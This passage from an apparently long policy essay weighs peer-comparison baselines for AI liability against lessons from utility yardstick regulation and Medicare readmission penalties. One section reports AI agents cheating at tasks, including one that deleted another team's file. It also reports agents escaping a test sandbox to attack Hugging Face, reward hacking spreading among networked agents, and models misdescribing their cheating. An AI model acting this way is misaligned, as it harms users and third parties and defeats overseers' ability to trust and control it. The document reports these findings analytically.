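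Small samples are also common. For the private tasks of the first ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning, the initial human scores came from two people, who got 97% and 98%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025). Sometimes even the answer key is doubtful. *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines* (2025) reports that people agreed with the supposedly correct answers only 69.7% of the time on average across nine tests. Some of the questions were about moral judgments, on which reasonable people differ. Doctors also disagree about some diagnoses, so a court would have to decide who was right before it could count anyone's errors.

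More detailed reporting would expose weak human baselines, although courts would still need better ones to replace them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could assist with chemical or biological weapons, asks developers to state how many people took part in a human baseline, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them, how long they had, and any important differences between the human test and the AI one. A legislature could require the same details for any human baseline used in court.

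### What is a general-purpose model comparable to?

Doctors do the same task as a diagnostic program, so there is a group to compare it with. Ramakrishnan's second objection is that general-purpose models may have no principled reference class. In one example, a general assistant running a house malfunctions and burns it down. In another, the government bans a video site such as TikTok, and a user asks a coding agent to build a near-perfect replacement and put it online. The agent does so, but the site contains illicit pornographic material that the agent generated. Ramakrishnan sees no plausible group of people whose error rate could serve as the baseline in either case.

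A baseline exists for the house, because houses without an AI assistant also burn down. A court could compare fires per 1,000 houses with and without one. The comparison would need risk adjustment, since the houses with assistants may be newer and their owners richer, but insurers routinely make such adjustments. A baseline for the coding agent is much harder to find, because hardly anyone builds a copy of a whole video platform alone, and a human programmer who did would not fill it with fabricated pornography by mistake.

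Comparing models with one another requires deciding what belongs in the comparison class. Ramakrishnan asks whether the class should include only models with the same architecture, or only those that use the same amount of computing power to answer. Should the comparison cover every task a model performs or just the one that went wrong? And should the class consist of models, or of complete products that other companies have built around them?

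Some of these questions have reasonable answers. A court could compare whole products that do the same job, whatever is inside them, since a victim doesn't care about a model's architecture and nobody would put robotaxis with different sensors into separate classes. Comparison is harder when several companies may have made the product. As Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) explain in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a developer trains the model, one or more deployers adapt it, and a user sets it to work. None of them sees the whole system, and the danger may come from the way its parts interact.

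Suppose a clinic's chatbot gives bad advice because the company that adapted it removed a warning. If the harm counts toward the original model's harm rate, the model's developer pays for another company's decision. If it counts only toward the adapted product's rate, a developer whose model is dangerous in a thousand small products may never appear in the comparisons. Many of those products would also be too small to have a meaningful rate.

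The most practical reply to Ramakrishnan is to judge a model separately on each task, comparing its medical advice with other medical advice and its code with other code. This works for common tasks with a clear human equivalent, but it divides the harms into very small groups. If a model injures 50 users in a year and courts recognize 200 tasks, the average task has one injury every four years. The tasks with the least data will often be the new ones, where nobody knows how the model behaves.

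Even on a common task, it is unclear what the user would have done without the AI. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain at 3 a.m. might otherwise have called a nurse, searched the web or gone back to sleep. Using the chatbot can be worse than calling the nurse but much better than going back to sleep. For driving, a court can assume that a person would have driven the same miles. But much of the use of a general-purpose model may replace no human service, so there is no obvious human rate to compare it with.

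### A worked example from cheating rates

Tests that give general-purpose models identical tasks seem to offer a ready source of peer baselines. The security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often AI agents cheat at ordinary tasks, scored as the share of runs with cheating, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one run in which an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

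The table treats five of the published scores as if they were rates of harm. Their mean is 25.3%, their median is 8.0% and the best is 0.8%.

| Model | Cheating rate | Against the mean | Against the median | Against the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | Passes | Passes | Fails |
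| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The same two models fail whether the baseline is the mean or the median. But the two worst models raise the mean so much that Gemini 4 Neon could cheat three times as often and still pass against it.

These five are a selection from the 20 models that Gray Swan tested, and whether a model passes can depend on which models are selected. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, so it would pass comfortably against the five models' mean of 25.3%. Adding Hydrogen itself and three other published scores (1.1% for GPT-6.2 Sol, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 14.1% for Claude Opus 5) lowers the mean to 18.3%, and Hydrogen narrowly fails even though its behavior is the same. This is Ramakrishnan's problem of the reference class, and it arises here even with one task, one tester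 and no dispute about the data.

The scores are also imprecise. Faisal gives a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which is wide enough to make close rankings among the better models unreliable. The two worst models are so far behind the better ones that the imprecision doesn't affect that comparison.

A more basic problem is that a model's cheating rate in a test doesn't measure how often it causes harm. Most cheating injures nobody, and honest mistakes may cause most injuries. Suppose one model cheats in 8% of tasks and one in 1,000 of its cheats harms someone, while another cheats in 4% of tasks and one in 100 of its cheats harms someone. The first model's cheating harms someone in 8 of every 100,000 tasks and the second's in 40, although the second cheats half as often. Gray Swan's average also weights its 25 scenarios equally, whereas real users may give a model one kind of task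 a thousand times as often as another.

A model's rate of cheating can change sharply with the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. A developer whose model did well when tested alone could therefore have a much worse record once customers ran it in teams.

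Other tests can also rank the companies differently. In cyber tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, with 475 runs per model, three OpenAI models cheated in 11.4% to 14.1% of runs and Claude 4.7 Opus in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. Those models were older than the ones at the top of Gray Swan's list, so the different ranking may be due to the models as well as the test. Counting cheating in real use would be harder still. The institute found that models asked about their cheating described it as wrong less than half the time, so a developer couldn't just ask its agents what they had done.

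The tests still have some value. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that cheating when little is at stake is a warning about more serious uses. Some evidence supports this view. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Faisal also describes Anthropic research in which models that learned to cheat in training went on to worse misbehavior. A developer that releases a model after seeing it cheat in half its test runs has had a clear warning. A plaintiff could use that score in an ordinary negligence case as evidence of what the developer knew, without having to show what the other models scored.

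## What did utility regulation learn from comparing firms?

Regulators of water and electricity companies have compared firms to set prices since the 1990s. Laying a second set of water mains under every street would be wasteful, so most households have only one supplier, which could charge what it liked if the state didn't limit its prices. A fair limit depends on what a well-run network costs. The company knows this far better than the regulator, and it gains by exaggerating. A court would be in much the same position if it asked an AI developer how safe its system could have been.

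Regulators traditionally let a company charge enough to cover its costs, plus a reasonable return. But a company that saves £1 under this rule must cut its prices by £1, so it gains nothing from the effort. *On the optimality of the yardstick regulation in the presence of dynamic interaction* (Bisceglia, Cellini and Grilli, 2019) presents a mathematical model in which a firm whose price always equals its own cost invests nothing in becoming more efficient.

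A regulator could instead fix the price for several years and let the company keep whatever it saves. This gives the company a strong incentive to cut costs, but the regulator has to guess the right price. Customers overpay for years if the guess is too high, and the company may run out of money to maintain the pipes if it is too low.

### Shleifer's rule

In 1985 the economist Andrei Shleifer suggested taking the price from other firms' costs. This is yardstick competition, regulation that sets each firm's price or reward from the results of comparable firms. Canoy, Hindriks and Vollaard (2000), who surveyed the idea for a Dutch government research bureau in *Yardstick competition*, describe the regulator as creating a "shadow" firm for each real one. If there are N firms and firm j has a cost of cⱼ per unit, firm i may charge

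pᵢ = Σ cⱼ / (N − 1)

where the sum covers every firm except i. This is a leave-one-out baseline, with cost in place of the rate of harm. Suppose three water companies each sell a million units a year.

| Company | Cost per unit | Price (average cost of the other two) | Profit per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £10 | £13 | £3 |
| B | £12 | £12 | £0 |
| C | £14 | £11 | −£3 |

If A cuts its cost to £9, its price stays at £13 and its profit rises to £4, so it keeps the whole saving. B's price falls to £11.50 and C's to £10.50. C now loses £3.50 on every unit and has to cut its costs or go bankrupt. If all three eventually cut their costs to £9, they all charge £9, and customers receive the savings.

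If all three companies instead charged the average cost of the whole group, A's saving of £1 would lower its own price by 33p, and A would keep only two-thirds of the saving. With N equal firms, a firm whose own cost is included in the average keeps (N − 1)/N of each saving.

A price equal to running costs leaves a firm no money to cover what it spent on reducing those costs. Shleifer therefore adds a lump-sum payment, which the regulator also bases on other firms' figures. Each firm receives the average amount that the others spent on cutting costs, so a firm that spends more than that bears the excess itself.

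Comparing firms is attractive because the regulator never has to find out how cheaply a water company could run. Each company decides whether an improvement would save more than it costs, and the comparison gives it a reason to decide honestly.

### What the rule takes for granted

The firms must be similar enough to compare. C might have high costs because it pumps water over mountains, in which case the rule would penalize it for its geography. A regulator can correct for differences it can observe and the company can't control, such as local wages. Old investment decisions are harder to correct for. A company that built too large a treatment works 30 years ago may look inefficient today even if its current managers are excellent. Canoy and colleagues add that the data and the comparison must be good enough to persuade a judge, because companies that dislike the result may sue. Shleifer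 thought that even a poorly adjusted comparison would probably work better than letting companies recover whatever they spent.

The companies must also believe the regulator will let them lose money. Otherwise C has no reason to improve. But a regulator can hardly let a city's only water company fail, so the usual compromise is to give inefficient firms more time. The Dutch electricity regulator, for example, limited the savings it demanded to 8% a year. Courts are in a stronger position because a judge who awards damages doesn't have to keep the defendant in business.

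Shleifer's model describes a single round in which the regulator announces the rule and the firms respond, but real regulators apply their rules for decades. Bisceglia and colleagues show that the rule still gives the ideal result over time if the firms begin with equal costs and each commits to an investment plan at the start. If their initial costs differ, the result is ideal only in the long run. If the firms keep adjusting their plans in response to one another, the rule never quite achieves the ideal, although it is likely to be better than no regulation. AI companies probably most resemble the firms in this last case, because they watch each other's releases closely.

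### Shocks that hit everyone

A further advantage of comparison is that it removes the effect of anything that changes every firm's costs equally. Write firm i's cost as cᵢ = θ + xᵢ, where θ is common to all firms and xᵢ is particular to firm i. Its profit per unit is then

pᵢ − cᵢ = (average of the other firms' x) − xᵢ

and θ has disappeared. Suppose dearer fuel adds £3 to everyone's costs in the example. The three companies' costs rise to £13, £15 and £17, their prices rise to £16, £15 and £14, and their profits don't change. The regulator needn't have predicted the fuel price or checked anyone's claims about it. That is sensible, because no water company can control what fuel costs.

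A peer baseline for AI systems would have the same advantage. If an icy winter raised the crash rate of every robotaxi fleet in a city, the baseline would rise too, and nobody would become liable because of the weather.

Unfortunately, the same algebra applies when θ is a safety flaw. Suppose three robotaxi companies buy pedestrian-detection software from the same supplier, and the software often misses people in dark coats. Without the flaw, the fleets would injure 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 people per million miles. The flaw raises each rate by 0.3.

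| Company | Rate without flaw | Baseline without flaw | Rate with flaw | Baseline with flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.90 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.55 | 1.0 | 0.85 |

Each company's position relative to its baseline is unchanged. Under an excess-harm rule, C pays for 0.15 injuries per million miles with or without the flaw, and A and B pay nothing. Yet any of the three could have found the flaw by testing the cars at night. The formula doesn't distinguish a danger that no firm could avoid from one that every firm ignored. A human baseline doesn't have this weakness, because human drivers don't use the software.

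Comparison can also discourage companies from fixing a shared flaw. Canoy and colleagues report a 1998 model by the economist Dalen in which yardstick competition strengthens a firm's incentive to make investments that help only itself and weakens its incentive to make investments that rivals can copy. The incentive weakens because a copied improvement lowers everyone's costs and the regulator then lowers everyone's price. If A discovered how to detect dark coats and published the method, B's and C's rates would fall and so would A's baseline. If A were judged against its peers, it would do better to keep the method to itself. Under strict liability, publishing it would not hurt A in court.

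This matters more for AI than for water because AI systems built on similar data and components may well make the same mistakes. But the British water industry has already had something close to a shared flaw.

### Water companies in England and Wales

The British government privatized the water industry in England and Wales in 1989. Ofwat, the economic regulator, reviews prices every five years. In the 1999 review described by Canoy and colleagues, it collected about 50 kinds of cost data and used statistical models to predict what each company should spend, given features such as the number of properties it billed. It then sorted the companies into five bands. Those in the worst band spent over 15% more than the models predicted. All companies had to become more efficient at a common rate, and the less efficient ones also had to catch up with the leaders over five years.

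Ofwat compared service as well as cost, using more than 20 indicators such as water pressure. Five companies with especially good service could raise their prices by an extra 0.5%, and five with especially poor service had to lower theirs by 0.5%. Without these adjustments, a company could look efficient just by letting its service get worse.

The comparison cost £15.8 million a year, or about 71p per customer. Canoy and colleagues, citing earlier British research, judged that it had successfully limited monopoly profits and made the companies more efficient. They found it much harder to say how well it had protected quality.

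Comparing firms also gave the state an unusual reason to oppose mergers. When two water companies merge, the regulator loses a comparator, and each remaining comparison becomes less reliable. British law therefore includes a special test for such mergers, and the companies usually had to offer price cuts to make up for the loss. In 1996 the authorities blocked two proposed mergers involving South West Water for this reason. Even so, the number of companies fell from 39 in 1989 to 26 in 2000. The *PR24 Final determinations summary* (2026) from the CMA, Britain's competition authority, implies that only 16 were left for the 2024 review: ten accepted Ofwat's decisions, five disputed them, and Thames Water's case is on hold.

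The Independent Water Commission, a government-appointed review led by Jon Cunliffe, concluded in its *Final Report* (July 2025) that Ofwat had relied too heavily on economic models and industry-wide benchmarks and had paid too little attention to individual companies. Poorly performing companies in particular said that they didn't get enough money to improve. They had an interest in saying so, but the commission largely agreed that the approach wasn't producing the improvements the industry needed.

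The commission's criticism of maintenance spending is the most relevant to AI. Ofwat based its allowances partly on what companies had spent in the past. If they had all spent too little on replacing old pipes, the next allowance could be too low as well, and the commission thinks this may have happened over several reviews. Comparing companies would not have revealed the problem, because a company that neglected its pipes would have looked normal beside others doing the same. Since 2014 companies have also been able to count unspent maintenance money as an efficiency saving and pay it out as dividends.

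The commission wanted to keep benchmarking, which it still considers necessary to protect customers from monopolies, but it also wanted engineers and financial experts to get to know each company and balance the models with their own judgment. It proposed setting maintenance money aside so that companies couldn't spend it on anything else. Ofwat (2026) has since said it is taking a more supervisory approach. In a draft decision on the condition of companies' assets, it described sewers that run by gravity as one of the few areas in which it could meaningfully compare costs, because the work is much the same everywhere, whereas treatment plants differ too much.

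Five companies disputed the 2024 review before the CMA, and Oxera's *Depiction of CMA PR24 water redeterminations* (2026) puts the extra revenue they won at £463 million, 17% of what they had requested. According to its *Base Costs Modelling*, the CMA had responded to criticism of Ofwat's models by proposing a simpler set. Water UK, the companies' trade body, called this "faith-based" reliance on statistics that took little account of engineering, though its view needs some discounting because its members stood to gain from higher allowances. After three decades of detailed accounts from companies that all do the same job, the industry and its regulators still had not agreed on how to measure a company's reasonable costs, and lawyers for an AI company would have at least as much to dispute.

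### Electricity networks and the value of a padded bill

Norway and the Netherlands have used a different method, data envelopment analysis (DEA), for their local electricity networks. DEA compares each company with the real company, or mixture of real companies, that delivers at least as much at the lowest cost. A company that spends €100 million where the best mixture would spend €70 million scores 70%. Companies that no other company or mixture beats score 100% and form the "frontier". DEA therefore gives each company a baseline set by the best performers among its peers and adjusted for what it delivers.

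Norway has had far more companies to compare than Britain. In *A new perspective*, Poudineh and Jamasb (2015) studied investment by 129 Norwegian distribution companies from 2004 to 2010. Investment adds to a company's costs and can therefore make it look inefficient, so they calculated how much an investment must improve efficiency for the company not to lose revenue by making it.

How much could a company gain by manipulating such a comparison? Jamasb, Nillesen and Pollitt (2004), in *Strategic behaviour under regulatory benchmarking*, worked this out with accounts from 28 utilities in the northeastern United States. They imagined a regulator that used DEA scores to set each company's revenue for five years. The company begins with its actual operating costs and has to reach the efficient level by the end. If its score is s, it must therefore cut its costs each year by

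X = 1 − s^(1/5)

so a score of 67.6% means cuts of 7.5% a year. As in the Netherlands, no company has to cut by more than 8%, apart from a further 1% a year for general progress in the industry. The researchers then changed one thing at a time and recalculated what customers would pay towards operating costs.

| Change before the review | Effect on the company's allowed revenue |
|---|---|
| A mid-ranking company raises its costs by 1% | +0.4% |
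| The same company raises its costs by 5% | +3.6% |
| The same company raises its costs by 10% | +8.7% |
| A frontier company raises its costs by 10% | +10.0% |
| The mid-ranking company merges with a frontier company | +10.1% (for the two together) |
| The regulator gives fixed weights to the outputs it measures | −7.5% (for one frontier company) |

If the mid-ranking company inflates its costs slightly, the comparison works fairly well. The company gets a lower score and a tougher target, and recovers less than half of the extra cost. It recovers any of it only because its revenue starts from its own costs and falls gradually. If it inflates its costs further, the required cuts reach the 8% limit, and customers pay nearly all of the additional padding. The limit is meant to spare weak companies from impossible targets, but it also rewards them for inflating their costs.

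The frontier company recovers everything for a different reason. It still scores 100% after its costs rise, because DEA lets a company serve as its own comparator. Shleifer's rule excludes a company's own costs to prevent this.

The merger earns the two companies about $59 million over five years, even though it saves no money, because it removes one of them from the standard by which the regulator judged the other. The merger also raises the score of another utility in the sample from 57.6% to 67.3%. The British electricity regulator has estimated that each such merger costs £32 million in lost information, and it reduces the merged companies' revenue accordingly.

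These are calculations of what manipulation could earn, not evidence that any of the 28 utilities did it. Some evidence of actual manipulation comes from a survey of eight electricity regulators by Jamasb and colleagues. All eight had seen companies move costs between businesses in ways that might have been gaming, as well as possible attempts to influence the method itself. The researchers acknowledge that telling gaming from ordinary business decisions takes judgment. They also cite a study which found that Chilean electricity companies' costs fell in the first years after each price review and rose again before the next one.

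### Could the companies agree not to improve?

Yardstick competition depends on firms trying to outdo each other, but they would often be better off if none of them tried. In another version of the example with three water companies, each has costs of £12 per unit and sells a million units a year. Each could save £1 per unit by reorganizing, but its managers would pay £600,000 a year to avoid the effort and the disputes with staff.

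A company that reorganizes alone keeps its price of £12, saves £1 million and comes out £400,000 ahead. The other two have to lower their prices to £11.50 and lose £500,000 each. If all three reorganize, the price falls to £11, customers get the whole saving, and the managers get nothing for their effort. They would all have been better off if none had reorganized, but each does better by reorganizing, whatever the others do.

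In a single round, therefore, the companies compete. Over many years they might learn not to. Suppose they all avoid reorganizing, on the understanding that if one breaks ranks, the others will compete from the next year onward. Breaking ranks gains £400,000 once and then costs £600,000 a year. If next year's money is worth a fraction d of this year's, the understanding holds when

0.4 < 0.6 × d / (1 − d)

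which means that d must be above 0.4. Most companies value next year's profit much more highly than that.

A leave-one-out baseline at least makes the understanding harder to keep. If the regulator included each company's own costs in the average, a company that reorganized alone would have its price cut by 33p and gain only about £67,000. The understanding would then hold whenever d was above 0.1. Canoy and colleagues also argue, without numbers, that leaving out a firm's own costs gives it a strong reason to cheat on the others.

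Firms could also collude by exaggerating their costs. A leave-one-out rule gives less protection against this, because a firm's own report doesn't affect its own price. A firm gains nothing by exaggerating alone, but firms can agree to raise each other's prices this way at no loss to themselves. The obvious remedy is to audit the reported costs.

Shleifer thought collusion was a real limitation but saw several obstacles to it. When a price falls, the other firms may not know which firm cut its costs, so they can't punish it. A firm can hide a cost cut less easily in a group of three than in a group of 30. The regulator can also threaten to use a different yardstick for a firm whose costs are far above those of a very similar one. Canoy and colleagues concluded that collusion was less of a problem under this kind of regulation than in other markets, and thought it fairly unlikely among British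 water companies.

Unlike water companies, AI companies compete for customers. A robotaxi company that became much safer could advertise the fact, which gives it a reason to break a tacit agreement to hold back on safety, even if its liability doesn't change. Collusion is a greater worry for harms to people who aren't customers and for dangers that customers can't see. There are also few companies, and they can often learn about one another's safety from public crash reports, so they would soon notice if one of them broke the agreement.

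### What carries over to AI liability

Regulators have found no minimum number of firms that makes a comparison reliable. A rough calculation shows why. Suppose that circumstances beyond the companies' control, such as the weather in the cities they serve, make their injury rates vary with a standard deviation of 20% of the average. If n companies are otherwise equally good, the difference between one company's rate and the average of the others has a standard deviation of

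20% × √(1 + 1/(n − 1))

The error is 28% with two companies, 22% with five and 21% with 16. Adding companies beyond five hardly reduces it, because most of the remaining error comes from the circumstances of the company being judged, which averaging over its rivals can't remove.

Risk adjustment can remove some of the effect of driving conditions, but regulators need many firms to do it. To estimate how much ice adds to the crash rate, a statistician needs several fleets that drive on ice and several that don't. Each further correction, such as for darkness or narrow streets, needs more variation between companies. With four companies and three corrections, a model could fit the data perfectly without showing which companies were careful. Ofwat had 26 companies in 1999 and still used only a few explanatory factors in each of its models.

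Robotaxi companies are easier to compare than water companies because two of them can drive the same streets in the same week. A court could compare their crash rates street by street, with fewer corrections for local conditions. A robotaxi company that operates alone in an area is like a regional water monopoly, and there may be too few others to compare it with. Mergers would leave even fewer, so a country that adopted a peer baseline would have a new reason to worry when one AI company bought another.

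The case for leaving a company's own results out of the baseline is strongest when the company is large. Including them reduces what the company pays under an excess-harm rule, as in the earlier example of a fleet with 70% of all driving. It also reduces what the fleet gains from being careful. Suppose the fleet is above the baseline and could prevent one more injury that would cause a $100,000 loss. With a pooled baseline, preventing the injury also lowers the baseline, so the company's payment falls by only $30,000. The company would therefore refuse to spend $50,000 to prevent the $100,000 loss. With a leave-one-out baseline, its payment would fall by the full $100,000.

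That incentive disappears once the company is below the baseline, and tort law can't easily copy Shleifer's rule to fix this. His rule gives A a profit for beating the others and C a loss for falling behind, so both gain from every further saving. A liability rule can make C pay but doesn't normally reward A. Suppose three robotaxi companies each drive 100 million miles, and the average loss per injury is $100,000.

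| Company | Injuries | Leave-one-out baseline | Shleifer's rule | Excess-harm rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 130 | Receives $3 million | Pays nothing |
| B | 120 | 120 | Pays nothing | Pays nothing |
| C | 140 | 110 | Pays $3 million | Pays $3 million |

Suppose A could prevent ten more injuries for $500,000. The injuries would cost their victims $1 million, so the work is worth doing. A would receive another $1 million under Shleifer's rule but nothing under the excess-harm rule, which would therefore give it no reason to spend the money.

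A court can't solve this by paying A, because only injured people receive damages. The 100 people A's cars injured don't owe A anything, and C's victims need C's money themselves.

A legislature could also create the same incentives by holding each company strictly liable and then paying it a rebate equal to the average harm caused by the others. A would pay $10 million to its victims and receive $13 million, while C would pay $14 million and receive $11 million. Every victim would get compensation, and every company would save the full cost of each injury it prevented. But someone would have to fund the rebates, which total $36 million.

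Utility regulators seldom have to find the money to reward efficient companies. Canoy and colleagues note that regulators usually may not pay companies directly, for fear that the companies would gain too much influence over the officials who decide the payments. Instead, an efficient water company's customers reward it by paying a price above its costs. A robotaxi company can charge its passengers but not the pedestrians who also benefit when its cars avoid accidents.

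## What did penalties for hospital readmissions achieve?

Since October 2012, Medicare, the American public insurance program mainly for people aged 65 and over, has paid less to hospitals whose patients are readmitted too often. This policy, the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, is closer to AI liability than water pricing is, because it compares hospitals by what happens to their patients rather than by what they spend. It also covers about 2,800 hospitals, so it avoids Ofwat's problem of having too few companies to compare. That makes it a fairly favorable test for a relative standard.

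Congress created the program in the Affordable Care Act of March 2010. CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, defines a readmission in *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* as an unplanned return within 30 days of leaving the hospital. The return counts even if the patient goes to a different hospital for a different reason, so if a man recovers from pneumonia and is hospitalized with a broken hip two weeks later, that counts as a pneumonia readmission. The program began with heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia, and now also covers chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, coronary bypass surgery, and planned hip and knee replacements.

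### How the penalty works

For each condition, CMS calculates

ratio = predicted readmissions / expected readmissions

The expected number comes from risk adjustment, in which a statistical model estimates each patient's chance of readmission at an average hospital, given the patient's age and other illnesses. It might give a fairly healthy 70-year-old a 12% chance and an 88-year-old with kidney disease a 30% chance. Adding up these chances gives the number of readmissions an average hospital would have had with the same patients.

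MedPAC's *Mandated report* (2018), from the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, describes the predicted number as a blend of the hospital's own rate and the national rate. The fewer patients a hospital has, the more weight the national rate gets. A hospital with 30 heart failure patients can easily have three extra readmissions by chance, and the blending keeps this from looking like bad care.

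CMS then reduces all of the hospital's base Medicare payments for a year by

cut = m × Σ sₖ × max(0, ratioₖ − medianₖ)

Here sₖ is the share of the hospital's base payments that comes from condition k, and medianₖ is the median ratio among similar hospitals. A condition with fewer than 25 cases doesn't count. The factor m is the same for every hospital and keeps Medicare's total savings the same as they would have been without grouping similar hospitals. The maximum cut was 1% in the first year and 2% in the second, and has been 3% since fiscal year 2015.

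A hypothetical hospital received $100 million in base payments over the two years for which CMS collects data, including $10,000 for each patient with these conditions. It readmitted 120 of its 500 heart failure patients, while an average hospital would have readmitted 100 of them. Blending reduces the 120 to 110, so the ratio is 1.10. In this example, m is 1.

| Condition | Cases | Ratio | Median of similar hospitals | Share of payments | Cut |
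|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 500 | 1.10 | 1.02 | 5% | 0.40% |
| Pneumonia | 600 | 1.05 | 1.01 | 6% | 0.24% |
| Heart attack | 300 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 3% | None |
| Hip or knee replacement | 20 | 1.30 | 1.00 | 0.2% | None (too few cases) |

The total cut is 0.64%. If the hospital's base payments in the penalty year are $50 million, it loses $320,000. Its excellent record with heart attacks doesn't reduce the cut, which would be only 0.34% if good results could offset bad ones.

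Because the program has no such offset, it penalizes most hospitals. About half exceed the median for any one condition, and exceeding it for a single condition is enough to be penalized. HFMA's *FY 2027 IPPS LTCH PPS Final Rule Summary* (2026), from an association of hospital finance managers, gives the official estimate that 2,358 of 2,832 eligible hospitals (83%) will lose money in the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The penalties are mostly small, averaging 0.48% of the penalized hospitals' payments. In the previous year, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *CMS*, only 8.1% of hospitals faced cuts of 1% or more.

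Small percentages can still provide a strong incentive. In the example, the hospital's predicted number of heart failure readmissions is 8 above the threshold, and they cost it $200,000 a year. Each readmission stays in the data for two annual penalties, so the 8 eventually cost $400,000, or $50,000 each. That is five times what Medicare pays for an admission. The reason is that the formula divides the excess by the expected number of readmissions but multiplies it by the payments for every patient with the condition. The multiplier is therefore

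1 / (national readmission rate)

which is 5 for a condition with a 20% rate. MedPAC points out that it is 25 for a procedure with a 4% rate, such as a hip or knee replacement, and warns that large multipliers could distort clinical decisions. Blending weakens the incentive again. If the hospital prevented one heart failure readmission, its predicted number would fall by only half, and it would save about $25,000.

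### How far did readmissions fall?

*Readmissions, Observation, and the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* (Zuckerman et al., 2016) examined monthly readmission rates at 3,387 hospitals from October 2007 to May 2015. Zuckerman and colleagues worked for the federal health department, which runs the program. After risk adjustment, the readmission rate fell from 21.5% to 17.8% for the three conditions the program originally targeted, and from 15.3% to 13.1% for all other conditions.

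Most of the fall came before any hospital had paid a penalty, as their estimates of the monthly change show (in percentage points).

| Period | Targeted conditions | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the law (October 2007 to March 2010) | −0.017 | −0.008 |
| After the law, before penalties (April 2010 to September 2012) | −0.103 | −0.061 |
| After penalties began (October 2012 to May 2015) | −0.005 | −0.004 |

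Penalties depend on readmissions in earlier years, so hospitals had a reason to act as soon as the law passed. But progress almost stopped just as the maximum penalty was rising from 1% to 3%. Zuckerman and colleagues suggest that hospitals made their big changes early and couldn't keep up the pace.

The other conditions give a rough idea of what would have happened without the program. After the law passed, the monthly decline sped up by 0.086 percentage points for targeted conditions and by 0.054 for the rest. Over 30 months, the difference of 0.032 comes to about one percentage point of the 3.7-point fall for targeted conditions. This estimate of the program's effect could be too low, since a hospital that plans discharges better probably does so for everyone. It could also be too high, because targeted conditions started with more readmissions and so had more that were easy to prevent.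 The two falls were similar as a proportion of their starting rates, at 17% for targeted conditions and 14% for the rest.

*Comparison of Hospital Readmission After Total Hip and Total Knee Arthroplasty* (Ramaswamy, Marchese and colleagues, 2019) offers a closer comparison, between hip and knee replacements, which the program targets, and spinal surgery, which it doesn't cover. Readmissions after hip and knee replacements fell by 0.018% a month, while those after spinal surgery stayed flat.

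The rules gave some hospitals much more to lose than others, so if the penalties worked, those hospitals should have improved more. The economist Atul Gupta used this difference to estimate the penalties' effect. *Impacts of Performance Pay for Hospitals* (Gupta 2021) attributes two-thirds of the observed fall in readmissions to hospitals' response to the penalty, and about half of that effect to better care. According to an earlier version of the paper, the other mechanism was that hospitals became less willing to admit patients who came back.

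Other economists doubt that the program had much effect. Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, argue that most earlier methods couldn't isolate the program's effect, and they estimate that it did little. Published estimates of the reduction range from nearly zero to about one percentage point. A modest reduction seems most likely, though much smaller than the national trend suggests.

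### When patients look sicker on paper

Part of the measured fall in readmissions may have come from changes in how hospitals recorded diagnoses. The risk adjustment uses these diagnoses, so a hospital that records more of them makes its patients look sicker and raises its expected number of readmissions.

Suppose the invented hospital starts listing every chronic illness its heart failure patients have, and the expected number of readmissions rises from 100 to 108. It still readmits 120 people. The blended number rises to 114, but the ratio falls from 1.10 to about 1.06, and the heart failure penalty falls by more than half.

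In 2018 Ibrahim and colleagues estimated how much this mattered by comparing hospitals in the program with small rural hospitals that were exempt from it. MedPAC reports that changes in patients' recorded severity accounted for 63% of the reduction in risk-adjusted readmissions, and an actual decline beyond that of the exempt hospitals accounted for the other 37%.

MedPAC thinks the rural hospitals were a poor comparison. Medicare reimburses their costs, so they had little reason to record diagnoses thoroughly, whereas a new payment system in 2008 had given other hospitals a strong incentive to do so. In about 90% of the rural hospitals, a patient can also move from acute to recovery care without leaving the bed, so "discharge" means something different there. In 2010, auditors also began challenging short, doubtful admissions at other hospitals, so the patients who were still admitted may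 really have been sicker.

These are good reasons to doubt that the program caused all the extra coding, but much weaker reasons to trust the measured fall in readmissions, because the coding distorts the trend whatever caused it. *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* found that recorded severity jumped in January 2011, when CMS gave hospitals more spaces for secondary diagnoses on the claim form. Larger hospitals had the biggest increases. If the additional diagnoses had revealed much about patients, readmissions should have become easier to predict, but the changes in recorded severity under the policies were associated with only about a 1% improvement in predictive accuracy.

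A comparative standard provides some protection against changes in coding. CMS calculates expected readmissions from the same period's national results, so if every hospital recorded twice as many diagnoses, the average ratio would hardly change and neither would the penalties. Coding shifts penalties only when some hospitals do more of it than others, and it shifts them to hospitals with fewer clerks, whose patients look healthier on paper than they are.

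### Bad years followed by better ones

A hospital with an unusually bad year will probably do better the next year even if it changes nothing, because part of the bad result was luck. Statisticians call this regression to the mean.

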